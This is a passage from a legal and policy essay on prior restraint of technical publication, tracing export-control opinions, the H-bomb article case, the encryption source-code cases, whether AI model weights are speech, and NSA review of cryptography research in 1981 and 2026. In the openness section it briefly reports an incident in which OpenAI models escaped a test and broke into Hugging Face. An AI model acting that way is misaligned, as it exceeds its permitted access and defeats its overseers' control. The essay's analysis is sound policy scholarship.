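Constitutional protection here depends on the speaker's part in what the recipient does, not on the size of the audience. A firm that emails a missile drawing to one foreign customer therefore has little protection, while an author who publishes the same drawing worldwide has much more, even though publication seems the greater security risk.

Later in July 1981, the office reached a similar view of rules proposed by the Commerce Department. The U.S. Department of Justice observed that courts had never held that scientific and technical material deserved less than full protection. According to the summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, rules that punished people after publication could have covered far more conduct than a licensing system could.

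By 1984 State had another draft, which let companies and universities disclose unclassified data to their full-time foreign employees. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the office welcomed this but pointed out that staff would still need written consent to talk to a foreign student, a conference visitor or a friend. Calling the permission "consent" made no constitutional difference. The office also did not know how the government could "recapture" information that an agency had released by mistake, and could not conceive of circumstances in which restricting its export would be constitutional. That remark appears in a footnote to an advisory memo, but it suggests a carve-out covering files already online, like the one in the gun rule, might be open to challenge.

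State issued the revised ITAR in December 1984 without the note, though it still argued in 2015 that the duty had never gone away.

### The hydrogen bomb article

According to Mark and Scher, only one court has directly considered whether the government can stop a private publisher from printing information that is "born secret", meaning Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Such information is secret even if no official has classified it, and an author can produce it without seeing a government document. The Act lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure.

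In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was preparing an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance. He had pieced together from public sources and interviews how a small fission explosion sets off the much larger fusion stage. The magazine wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. A draft reached the Energy Department, which said that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and in March the government sued.

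Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed parts while the case went on. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes an enormous industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were a work of history and no statute had authorised the government to suppress them. Like the Fifth Circuit in the gun-file case decades later, he compared the harm from the two possible mistakes, reasoning that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights but wrongly letting it publish could contribute to a nuclear war.

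This seems to fall short of Stewart's standard. Stewart had asked whether damage would surely and immediately follow, but Warren had found only that the article might speed up a weapons programme. The size of the possible catastrophe decided the case, making up for a low and unknown probability. A government could use the same reasoning for almost any publication connected with weapons of mass destruction.

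The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, Charles Hansen, a California programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a long letter to a US senator describing much the same design and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley, but on 16 September 1979 the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article that November. No higher court ruled on the injunction or on the born-secret theory.

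In the previous section's terms, q was high from the start, because an amateur could assemble the design from public sources. The lawsuit probably raised it further. By asking a judge to suppress Morland's account, the government revealed that it was roughly right, and the prosecution had angered Hansen. Banning a named work outright has this disadvantage whenever others can reproduce the work. A confidential licence decision would reveal less, at least until somebody appealed.

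### Source code in the encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the source code and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, represented by the digital-rights group EFF, and on 15 April 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code is speech for First Amendment purposes. In his next motion, he argued that the ITAR definition of software also covered algorithms and design structures, "the very building blocks of mathematics and computer science" (EFF, 2016). Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for him on the ITAR. She ruled for him again in 1997, after encryption had moved to the EAR, partly because the new rules treated encryption software differently from other software.

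The government consistently answered that it was regulating what the code did. The U.S. Department of State gave this answer to Phil Karn, an engineer who wanted to export a disk of encryption code. The department let him export a book with the same code printed in it, but required a licence for the disk "because it can function to encrypt communications". It also said that the Justice Department's opinions did not apply to his disk, because they concerned technical data and the disk contained software.

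In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel rejected that answer by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code does not lose protection just because a computer can also run it. The panel then examined the licensing procedure, which fell short of *Freedman* on nearly every point. Officials could refuse any application that they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish within a "reasonable time", and applicants could not go to court.

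This ruling has no legal force today. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before the court could decide. Other courts still cite the withdrawn opinion. The Sixth Circuit's April 2000 decision in *Junger v. Daley* is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that a judge should weigh what the code can do when assessing the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules, so it never decided whether the licence requirement was valid.

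The Second Circuit applied this mixed approach in 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at the program's function. A publisher of source code can therefore lose a First Amendment challenge even when the court accepts that the code is speech.

### Whether model weights are speech

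Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code, which people write and read, because they are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't interpret without running the model or analysing it by computer. He compares them to object code, on which the Ninth Circuit panel had declined to rule, because they mostly serve to instruct a machine. He also borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's argument that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing one over is the best way to show somebody how it works. If everything that conveys information about itself were speech, the First Amendment would cover all conduct. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also treat distributing weights as conduct.

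Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might post weights as a protest against AI regulation, or a restriction might be so broad that people could no longer use AI models at all. He thinks the second problem is unlikely to arise often, because most people use closed models or access models through the cloud, so they don't need the weights.

In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, he, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield applied the argument to a California bill, SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against misuse. A developer of open weights probably couldn't take those precautions. They thought the bill would survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights had some expressive content, because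 it restricted weights for what they enable people to do. Courts would apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. But they thought a state would fail this test if it rejected every safety certification unread, or set a standard that it knew nobody could meet.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that developers engage in expression when they choose and weight the huge body of human writing that goes into a language model. The argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expression in its own right. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would differ starkly from one trained only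 on MSNBC transcripts. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody can read a model's raw numbers, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. Laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of such models would then face strict scrutiny, which requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes a similar argument from *Moody* and extends it to developers' choices about a model's objectives and guardrails.

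The compact disc comparison is weaker than it looks, because a player reproduces the song the musician recorded, whereas a model produces sentences its developer never chose and may well disagree with. Paradis concedes the difference but finds nothing in existing doctrine that makes it decisive. The argument about curation is better, and it would be very strong against a law that penalised models for their political slant. It has less force against a law triggered by a model's ability to break into computer networks, because such a law would apply whatever views the training data contained.

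The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Rozenshtein and his co-authors agree that a ban on models that criticise the government would be unconstitutional, and Paradis accepts that strict scrutiny does not always defeat a national security law. They disagree about rules triggered by a model's size or training computation. A rough threshold of that kind might survive intermediate scrutiny, but it would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny because it catches many harmless models and misses some dangerous small ones.

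A court could treat even a test of dangerous abilities as a judgement about content. Mark and Scher believe that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they note that examiners usually test a language model by reading its text. If a model fails because it wrote instructions for a biological weapon, a court may see a restriction on what the model can say and apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let it ban training for terrorist groups without proving that an attack was imminent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the work in Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents it as a starting point on a subject outside its own team's expertise.

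A developer suing in the Third Circuit would also have to satisfy the five-factor test for computer code that Defense Distributed failed.

### Papers, code and weights in one release

A developer that releases an open-weight model usually publishes a technical report and some source code with it. A licence that covered "the release" would restrain all three, although the law protects them differently.

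| Item | Main authority | Likely test for a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper on how to train the model | Pentagon Papers; the 1981 Justice Department opinions | Close to a ban on publishing; the government would need proof of direct and immediate harm |
| Source code for training or running it | *Junger* and *Corley* | Intermediate scrutiny if the rule targets what the code does |
| Weights | Unsettled | Anything from ordinary regulation to strict scrutiny |

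Commentators disagree on the order of the last two rows. Mark and Scher would protect the algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, more than the weights. Paradis would do the reverse, on the grounds that an algorithm is an instruction and a language model's weights are a compilation of speech. Both positions leave the paper strongly protected, and a good enough paper lets a well-funded rival train a similar model. A licence requirement for weights would still stop people who lack the money and computing power to do this.

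### A licence that could survive a challenge

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing regime for them should have First Amendment protections regardless. This seems right given the risks. Unneeded safeguards would slow the government somewhat and add to its work, but if weights are speech and the safeguards are missing, a court could strike down the whole scheme, and every model the scheme had held back could be released at once.

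Procedural safeguards don't make a licensing requirement lawful if it restricts too much speech, and the requirement also faces legal obstacles unrelated to free speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. Mark and Scher expect courts to require a new statute, since agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions this important. If Congress passed one, the cases above suggest that the licensing requirement would have to meet five conditions.

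1. A defined object. The licence should cover the weights of a trained model that someone intends to offer to the public, and expressly leave out papers, source code and discussion. Developers must also be able to read the definition. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a de facto US licensing system under a framework that the administration had not released, so that it was unclear which models it covered.
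2. A technical threshold. The official should apply a published test of a specific dangerous ability, and ask how far the model exceeds weights that anyone can already download. "Contrary to the national interest" would give officials the discretion that sank the rules in *Bernstein*.
3. A deadline. It should run from the day of submission, and if it passes without a decision the developer may publish.
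4. Reasons. A refusal should state which test the model failed and by how much. If the details are themselves dangerous, a judge can read them in private.
5. An appeal that the government has to start. The agency should go to court to defend its refusal, carry the burden of proof there, and get a ruling by a fixed date.

### Thirty days for one model

Suppose Congress requires a licence of this kind for models that can attack computer networks unaided. The official test has 40 simulated networks, and a model qualifies for a licence only if a review confirms that it breaks into fewer than 20. The best model with weights already available breaks into 12. A US developer submits a new model on 1 June and plans to release it on 1 July.

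The agency confirms within five days that it has everything it needs. By 20 June its testers have got the model to break into 30 of the networks. On 24 June the agency sends the developer a draft finding, and the developer replies that it has trained the model to refuse such requests. The testers remove that training in two days and get the same result. On 1 July the agency refuses the licence, gives these reasons in writing and files a case in federal court, which must rule by 31 July. Meanwhile the developer publishes its technical report and its code. If the model had broken into only 10 networks, the agency would have granted the licence, and the review would have delayed the developer by a month at most.

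A court might find even 30 days too slow. In a 1971 case on importing obscene photographs, the Supreme Court required customs officials to start court proceedings within 14 days of a seizure and finish them within another 60. But testing a model takes longer than examining photographs, so 30 days is probably defensible if the agency can show how it uses the time.

Delay is the most likely failure. An understaffed agency can declare the application incomplete on day 29 and restart the clock. The State Department took nearly two years to rule on Defense Distributed's files. The statute could allow only one request for more information and then keep the clock running, but a rushed agency might then refuse whatever it hadn't managed to test. That would resemble rejecting certifications without reading them, which the Lawfare article gives as an example of an unconstitutional policy.

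A licence requirement would be too broad if it covered every modified model. Users adapt a popular open model in thousands of ways, and each version is a new set of weights, so the agency would spend most of its time reviewing harmless changes, such as changes to a chatbot's writing style. But if modified models were exempt, a developer could get a weak version approved and let somebody else restore the dangerous ability with further training. It would be sensible to require a new application only when a change raises the test score, but a hobbyist may have no way to run the test.

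The licence also binds only people within reach of US law. Suppose that on 10 July, while the court is still considering the refusal, a Chinese company posts the weights of a model that gets into 32 of the 40 networks. The agency's case would then collapse much as the one against *The Progressive* did, and holding back the American model would protect nobody. The statute should end the restraint automatically when comparable weights become available. A developer that trains its next model through a foreign subsidiary to avoid the review would be harder to deal with.

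Silent refusals are the hardest failure to correct, because they leave nothing to appeal. On 28 June an official might telephone the developer, suggest withdrawing the application and mention the company's pending government contracts. The developer withdraws, and the agency's records show no refusal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had censored books unconstitutionally by sending warning notices to distributors, although it had no power to ban anything. A developer could rely on that case, but one that wants the contracts probably won't sue. The law could at least require the agency to log every contact with applicants and publish the number of withdrawals, so that outsiders would notice if half the applications were withdrawn in the last week of review.

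## Asking researchers to submit work voluntarily: cryptography in 1980 and 2026

An official can talk a developer out of a release over the telephone without a licensing law. Voluntary review turns such requests into a regular procedure but leaves the decision with the author. American cryptographers tried this in the early 1980s, and two AI companies did something similar in 2026. Both times the main reviewer was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign governments' codes and protects the US government's own.

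### The dispute that led to the first scheme

In 1977, shortly before the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, held a symposium with several important papers on cryptography, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that the society and the authors might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR. Meyer gave only a home address, but he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that their universities would have to support them in any legal trouble. One of those students, Ralph Merkle of Stanford, had another conflict with the NSA twelve years later.

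The Patent Office then used its power to impose secrecy on inventions described in patent applications. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, not to disclose the principles of his encryption device, or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not justify the order, set an end date or mention any appeal. After widespread protests the government withdrew the order that June.

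Research funding gave the NSA another source of influence. In 1980 its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, objected to two proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest to the National Science Foundation (NSF), and suggested that they seek NSA support instead. The NSF funded both. But Adleman's award required him to hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to sixty days while the government reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, rejected that wording and negotiated its own, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians had been "free from restraint -- until now".

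The government feared that open research would give other countries codes the NSA couldn't break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, and help them attack American ones. Some American encoding equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, so a single paper could shorten its life. But banks and other businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, and too much secrecy would have kept it from them.

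### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the agency but rejected the idea, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they accepted the need for some restraint only as a working hypothesis.

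The group's recommendations appeared in *Communications of the ACM* as Denning's *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (1981). As Wallerstein describes the plan, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they sent them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and explain any proposed change, deletion or delay as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask a committee of five for a second opinion, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers did not have to take part, and those who did were free to reject the result.

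Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought it was too difficult to separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one. He also expected the NSA to cite the group's report as proof that cryptography needed government controls.

By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers under the procedure. The NSA saw national security implications in two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. That is a good record in a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, but weak evidence that the scheme could stop a dangerous paper. Authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit, and the two disputes were evidently mild enough to settle.

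The NSA itself was not satisfied. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might reach a journal without the agency noticing. It also disliked reading manuscripts at the same time as the journals' referees, because other people already had copies by the time it objected.

### The Khufu paper

The NSA's worry about copies proved correct in 1989. Merkle, by then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had designed a fast cipher called Khufu. Xerox voluntarily submitted his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it to an internet discussion group, apparently against Merkle's wishes. Merkle presented the cipher at a leading cryptography conference the following year.

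The company, which had far more to lose by offending the government, had decided for the author. A professor with tenure could have ignored the same request. Gilmore had made no promise to anyone, and the voluntary scheme had no way to stop a third party who obtained the paper and disagreed with withholding it. The case doesn't show whether secrecy was necessary, because the harm the NSA feared, foreigners using a cipher it couldn't break, would have been hard to observe from outside.

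### The findings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration and the leading AI companies began private talks about the mathematics behind encryption, according to the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

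Rumours of a breakthrough spread online in late November. On 2 December, in the government's first public statement, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks that day to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA listed encryption methods to remove but did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened them.

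In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and did not disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

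The next day, press reports described requests that went well beyond publication. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Reuters cited two unnamed people as saying that all three had paused (The Jerusalem Post carried the story as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's work reportedly stopped in November. The NSA was also weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit how commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these were meant as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

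The two companies did not mention a pause in their statement, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That reads like an argument against a long pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more accommodating when he told a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when."

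### What had changed in 45 years

In 1981 the NSA probably knew more about cryptography than most of the researchers whose papers it read. It could recognise a dangerous result without being told why it mattered, but it often couldn't explain the danger without revealing its own secrets. In 2026 the companies had made the discoveries using their own models. The NSA still had the staff to assess the work, and it knew which government systems depended on the affected methods. But the companies, unlike the professors, had to tell the NSA what they had found before it could ask for anything.

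Far fewer parties now have to agree. The first scheme depended on a few dozen researchers and their journals, whereas the administration needed the cooperation of about three companies. The arrangement is therefore easier to set up, but it will only last while other developers lack comparable models. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on hacking tests, though the delay could be longer for new mathematics, which those tests do not measure. But two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too. (They have not revealed whether they found the same one.)

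An author who refused the NSA's advice in 1981 could publish anyway without penalty under the scheme. Nobody outside the talks knows what would happen to an AI company that refused in 2026. A developer may sell to the government or want its goodwill on other matters, including the government's quiet review of new models, so it has much the same reasons to comply as Xerox had.

The request to pause is also broader than the study group's scheme, which covered only manuscripts. Under that scheme, an author could continue the research whatever the agency thought of the paper. A pause stops the research, so there is no dangerous result to leak, but it also keeps researchers from finding flaws that defenders need to know about.

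### When a request becomes an order

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously restated the principle of *Bantam Books*, the case about warning notices to book distributors. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not threaten legal or regulatory punishment to suppress speech. A company asked to withhold a paper could therefore consider whether a reasonable person would understand the request as a threat. That depends on the official's power and choice of words, and on whether anyone has mentioned consequences. A request to stop an experiment is harder to challenge on this ground, since research is less clearly speech than a paper is.

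Voluntary cooperation can also become binding by contract. The NSF took a small step in this direction when it put the sixty-day delay into Adleman's grant. Security clearances would go much further, because people cleared for the most sensitive intelligence normally promise to submit related writing for review for the rest of their lives. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such a promise against a former CIA officer, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that his book revealed nothing classified. A mathematician at an AI company who accepted a clearance in order to keep working could end up with much less freedom to publish than an uncleared colleague.

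Without such a promise, the government has little legal power over the findings themselves. It can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced for it, and cryptography has no equivalent of the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with it. If the NSA directed that team's work, it would have a stronger argument that it controlled the results and could classify them.

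A "first look" that required researchers only to notify the NSA, and left them free to publish, would be a fairly light duty, though it would still need a legal basis. If they also had to wait for the NSA's approval, that would be a licensing requirement, and it would face the constitutional objections that defeated or weakened earlier ones.

Davida predicted that voluntary review would become compulsory, but the government never made the 1980s scheme for cryptography papers mandatory. Voluntary review did not settle the quarrel, though. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) listed NSA review of material for open meetings among several practices that had provoked conflict with academics. In 2026 the agency was considering rules that sounded mandatory within months of the first voluntary reports. If it adopts them, review will have become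 compulsory as Davida predicted, though not at the speed he expected.

### The case for voluntary review

Voluntary submission is appealing in large part because it is fast. Congress would need at least months to pass a licensing law, and the courts might take years to rule on it. The companies and the NSA could start talking as soon as there was something to discuss. VandeHei reports that the agency issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and that all three welcomed the guidance that followed.

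The reviewer also needs to understand the work, and few agencies in any field could match the NSA's expertise. Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually well suited to voluntary review because of this expertise, the field's small community, and the rarity of problem papers. He doubted that the government could evaluate individual papers as well in other sciences.

The legal risk is low as long as the arrangement stays voluntary, because an author who may decline has suffered no prior restraint for a court to strike down. The kind of blockbuster result that worried the NSA in 1982 did not slip past it in 2026, because the companies came forward themselves. They had good reason to, since they rely on the same encryption as everyone else. An author whose result threatens only other people might be less forthcoming.

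### What outsiders could not check

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers some results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum standards. These results were unrelated to the withheld weaknesses. Two weeks later the reviewers published their report. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The more important finding was that if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, at the highest security level each application could support.

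Readers of that assessment could learn how serious the problem was, which systems it affected and what to do, and they could check the reasoning because Anthropic had also published the mathematics. For the withheld findings, they had to trust a few people who had been told more. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, calling the discovery new and valid. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, saying that it was "a big deal" but that he could not give all the details.

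These witnesses are credible, but a hospital or a bank can't decide from their word alone which systems to replace first or whether to spend this year's budget or next year's. Officials denied any immediate and widespread threat in one notice and demanded immediate action in another. Outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still told businesses to upgrade quickly, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). That was sensible advice, but they would have given the same advice a year earlier because of quantum computers. The conflicting warnings also unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

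Secrecy is especially awkward when the reviewer is the NSA, because a weakness that nobody else knows about could help the agency read foreign communications. The NSA acted at least partly against that interest when it urged everyone to abandon the older methods. But outsiders still can't tell whether it wants a particular detail withheld to protect defenders or to preserve its own access. A company that thinks the NSA is wrong also has no known body to appeal to, whereas authors in 1981 could turn to the committee of five.

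Withheld results also lose the fundamental research exclusion from export control, so a company that agrees to keep a finding secret may need a licence to show it to a foreign cryptographer who could check it.

### Terms for a workable agreement

The 1981 scheme was vague on several points that matter to authors, and the 2026 arrangements, from what has been disclosed, are even vaguer.

| Term | 1981 scheme | Withheld findings of 2026 |
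|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the agency's reply | "Promptly" | None announced |
| Written reasons | Explanations where feasible | None published |
| Outside reviewers | Appeal committee of five | None announced |
| Date for disclosure | Author free to publish at any time | None announced |

The deadline should be short enough that companies keep submitting. The lattice review took two weeks and the NSF allowed itself sixty days, so thirty days with one extension seems realistic for a difficult result. If the agency doesn't answer in time, the company should be free to publish.

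The agency should then put any objection in writing, stating what harm it expects, which passages would cause that harm and how long a delay it wants. It can give sensitive details to a reviewer separately. The letter should also state that the company may refuse without penalty. That would make a later threat much easier to prove, though it would not remove all informal pressure.

Outside reviewers need access to the actual finding, and should work for neither the agency nor the company. The obvious candidates are the people who assessed the lattice results, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group has 21 members and had no stated formal authority when it appeared in November, according to Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. Several of its listed members work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France, so a rule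 that only people with US clearances may see a finding would exclude some of the best judges. The government could authorise named reviewers abroad instead. If an attack is practical to run, reviewers can test it without learning the method, by choosing a fresh example and asking the company to break it. Otherwise, they have to judge the attack on the written argument.

The date for disclosure is the hardest term to set. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw often give the maker about 90 days before they publish, but replacing the cryptography in a whole economy takes far longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, while a June 2026 presidential order gives federal agencies until 2035, with earlier dates for the most important systems. Keeping a method secret until 2035 would be futile if others found it in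 2027. Yet publishing it as soon as most systems had switched could expose old messages that adversaries have recorded and are waiting to decrypt.

A company could deal with this by disclosing in stages. It would first publish the reviewers' judgement of how serious the weakness is and which systems need replacing, then release the method on a date fixed at the start. Naming a vulnerable system would show attackers where to look, so the agency might reasonably ask for the most critical users to be told a few weeks before the first stage. The agency could postpone the second stage only by persuading the outside reviewers that defenders needed longer. If somebody else published the method or began using it, the delay would end at once.

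## Leaving publication free and controlling what comes after

Licensing and voluntary review both focus on the publication itself. A third response is to classify the few things that must stay secret and leave the rest free, then control what a reader would need to act on what is published. The United States adopted the first half of this policy for university research in the 1980s. In November 2026 BIS applied something like the second half to AI when it tightened controls on computing power and dropped its export-control classification for model weights.

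### The Corson report and Directive 189

In August 1982, days before an optics conference in San Diego, the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers on the programme, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was already studying such conflicts. It published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, that September.

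After secret briefings from intelligence agencies, the panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of useful Western technology, but found that very little of it had come through universities or open science. Restricting papers would therefore have done serious harm while closing only a minor route. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better research.

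It did leave a narrow grey area between classified and unrestricted work. Research belonged there only if it met four conditions:

1. the technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application;
2. it had identifiable direct military uses, or had both military and civilian uses and involved production techniques;
3. its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
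4. the United States was the only source of the information, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For such work, a funding agency could write into the contract that it would see manuscripts at the same time as the publisher and have 60 days to seek changes, but the university kept the right to publish.

The fourth condition serves much the same purpose as q, the chance that someone else publishes. An AI model that is far better at hacking than any downloadable one might meet all four conditions today but fail the fourth within months, once a Chinese developer releases a model that is just as good.

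President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, signed in September 1985, was simpler and had no grey area. It set a policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and it made classification the means of controlling federally funded research when national security required it. An agency that did not classify a project could not restrict its results except as statutes provided, which is an important exception because export control rests on statutes.

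The directive still appears to be in force in 2026. It has no expiry date, Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed it in November 2001, and the EAR exclusion that grew out of it remains. But the directive binds only federal agencies, and a president can replace it without asking Congress. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) aims to protect sensitive research without unduly slowing innovation, and Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) highlights its call for "novel security solutions". Better locks and background checks would be consistent with the directive, but new limits on what researchers may publish from unclassified work would not.

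### Testing the case for openness

Supporters of free publication argue that it helps defenders. People who can download a model can test it in ways its developer might not allow, and can keep their data on their own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) points to professionals who use open models for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers from publication depends on how fast each can act. A software company can often fix a published flaw in days, even if its users install the fix much later. Someone who publishes a way to make a virus more transmissible may leave vaccine makers months or years behind attackers. The argument that defenders gain more is therefore much stronger for computer security than for biology.

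Openness is also not the only way to get these benefits. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes export controls on open models but questions some of the claims made for them. Developers had built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama, which shows that open weights speed adaptation, but the most advanced abilities have historically come from closed models with a lot of computing power. Outside audits can provide some of the transparency that open weights do not. The article suggests judging each model separately and giving the riskiest ones only to vetted researchers, which is a form of review before publication.

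Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe either. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) compares the release of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, with an incident OpenAI disclosed five days later, in which its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The comparison is a fair argument against regulating only open models. But OpenAI could at least shut its models down, whereas Moonshot, the company behind K3, can't shut down the copies people have downloaded.

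There is better evidence for the argument about unilateral control. On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that let anyone download and run it. Z.ai must have prepared the release earlier, so the timing is weak evidence that the order prompted it, but customers who had lost one American supplier immediately had a Chinese alternative. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

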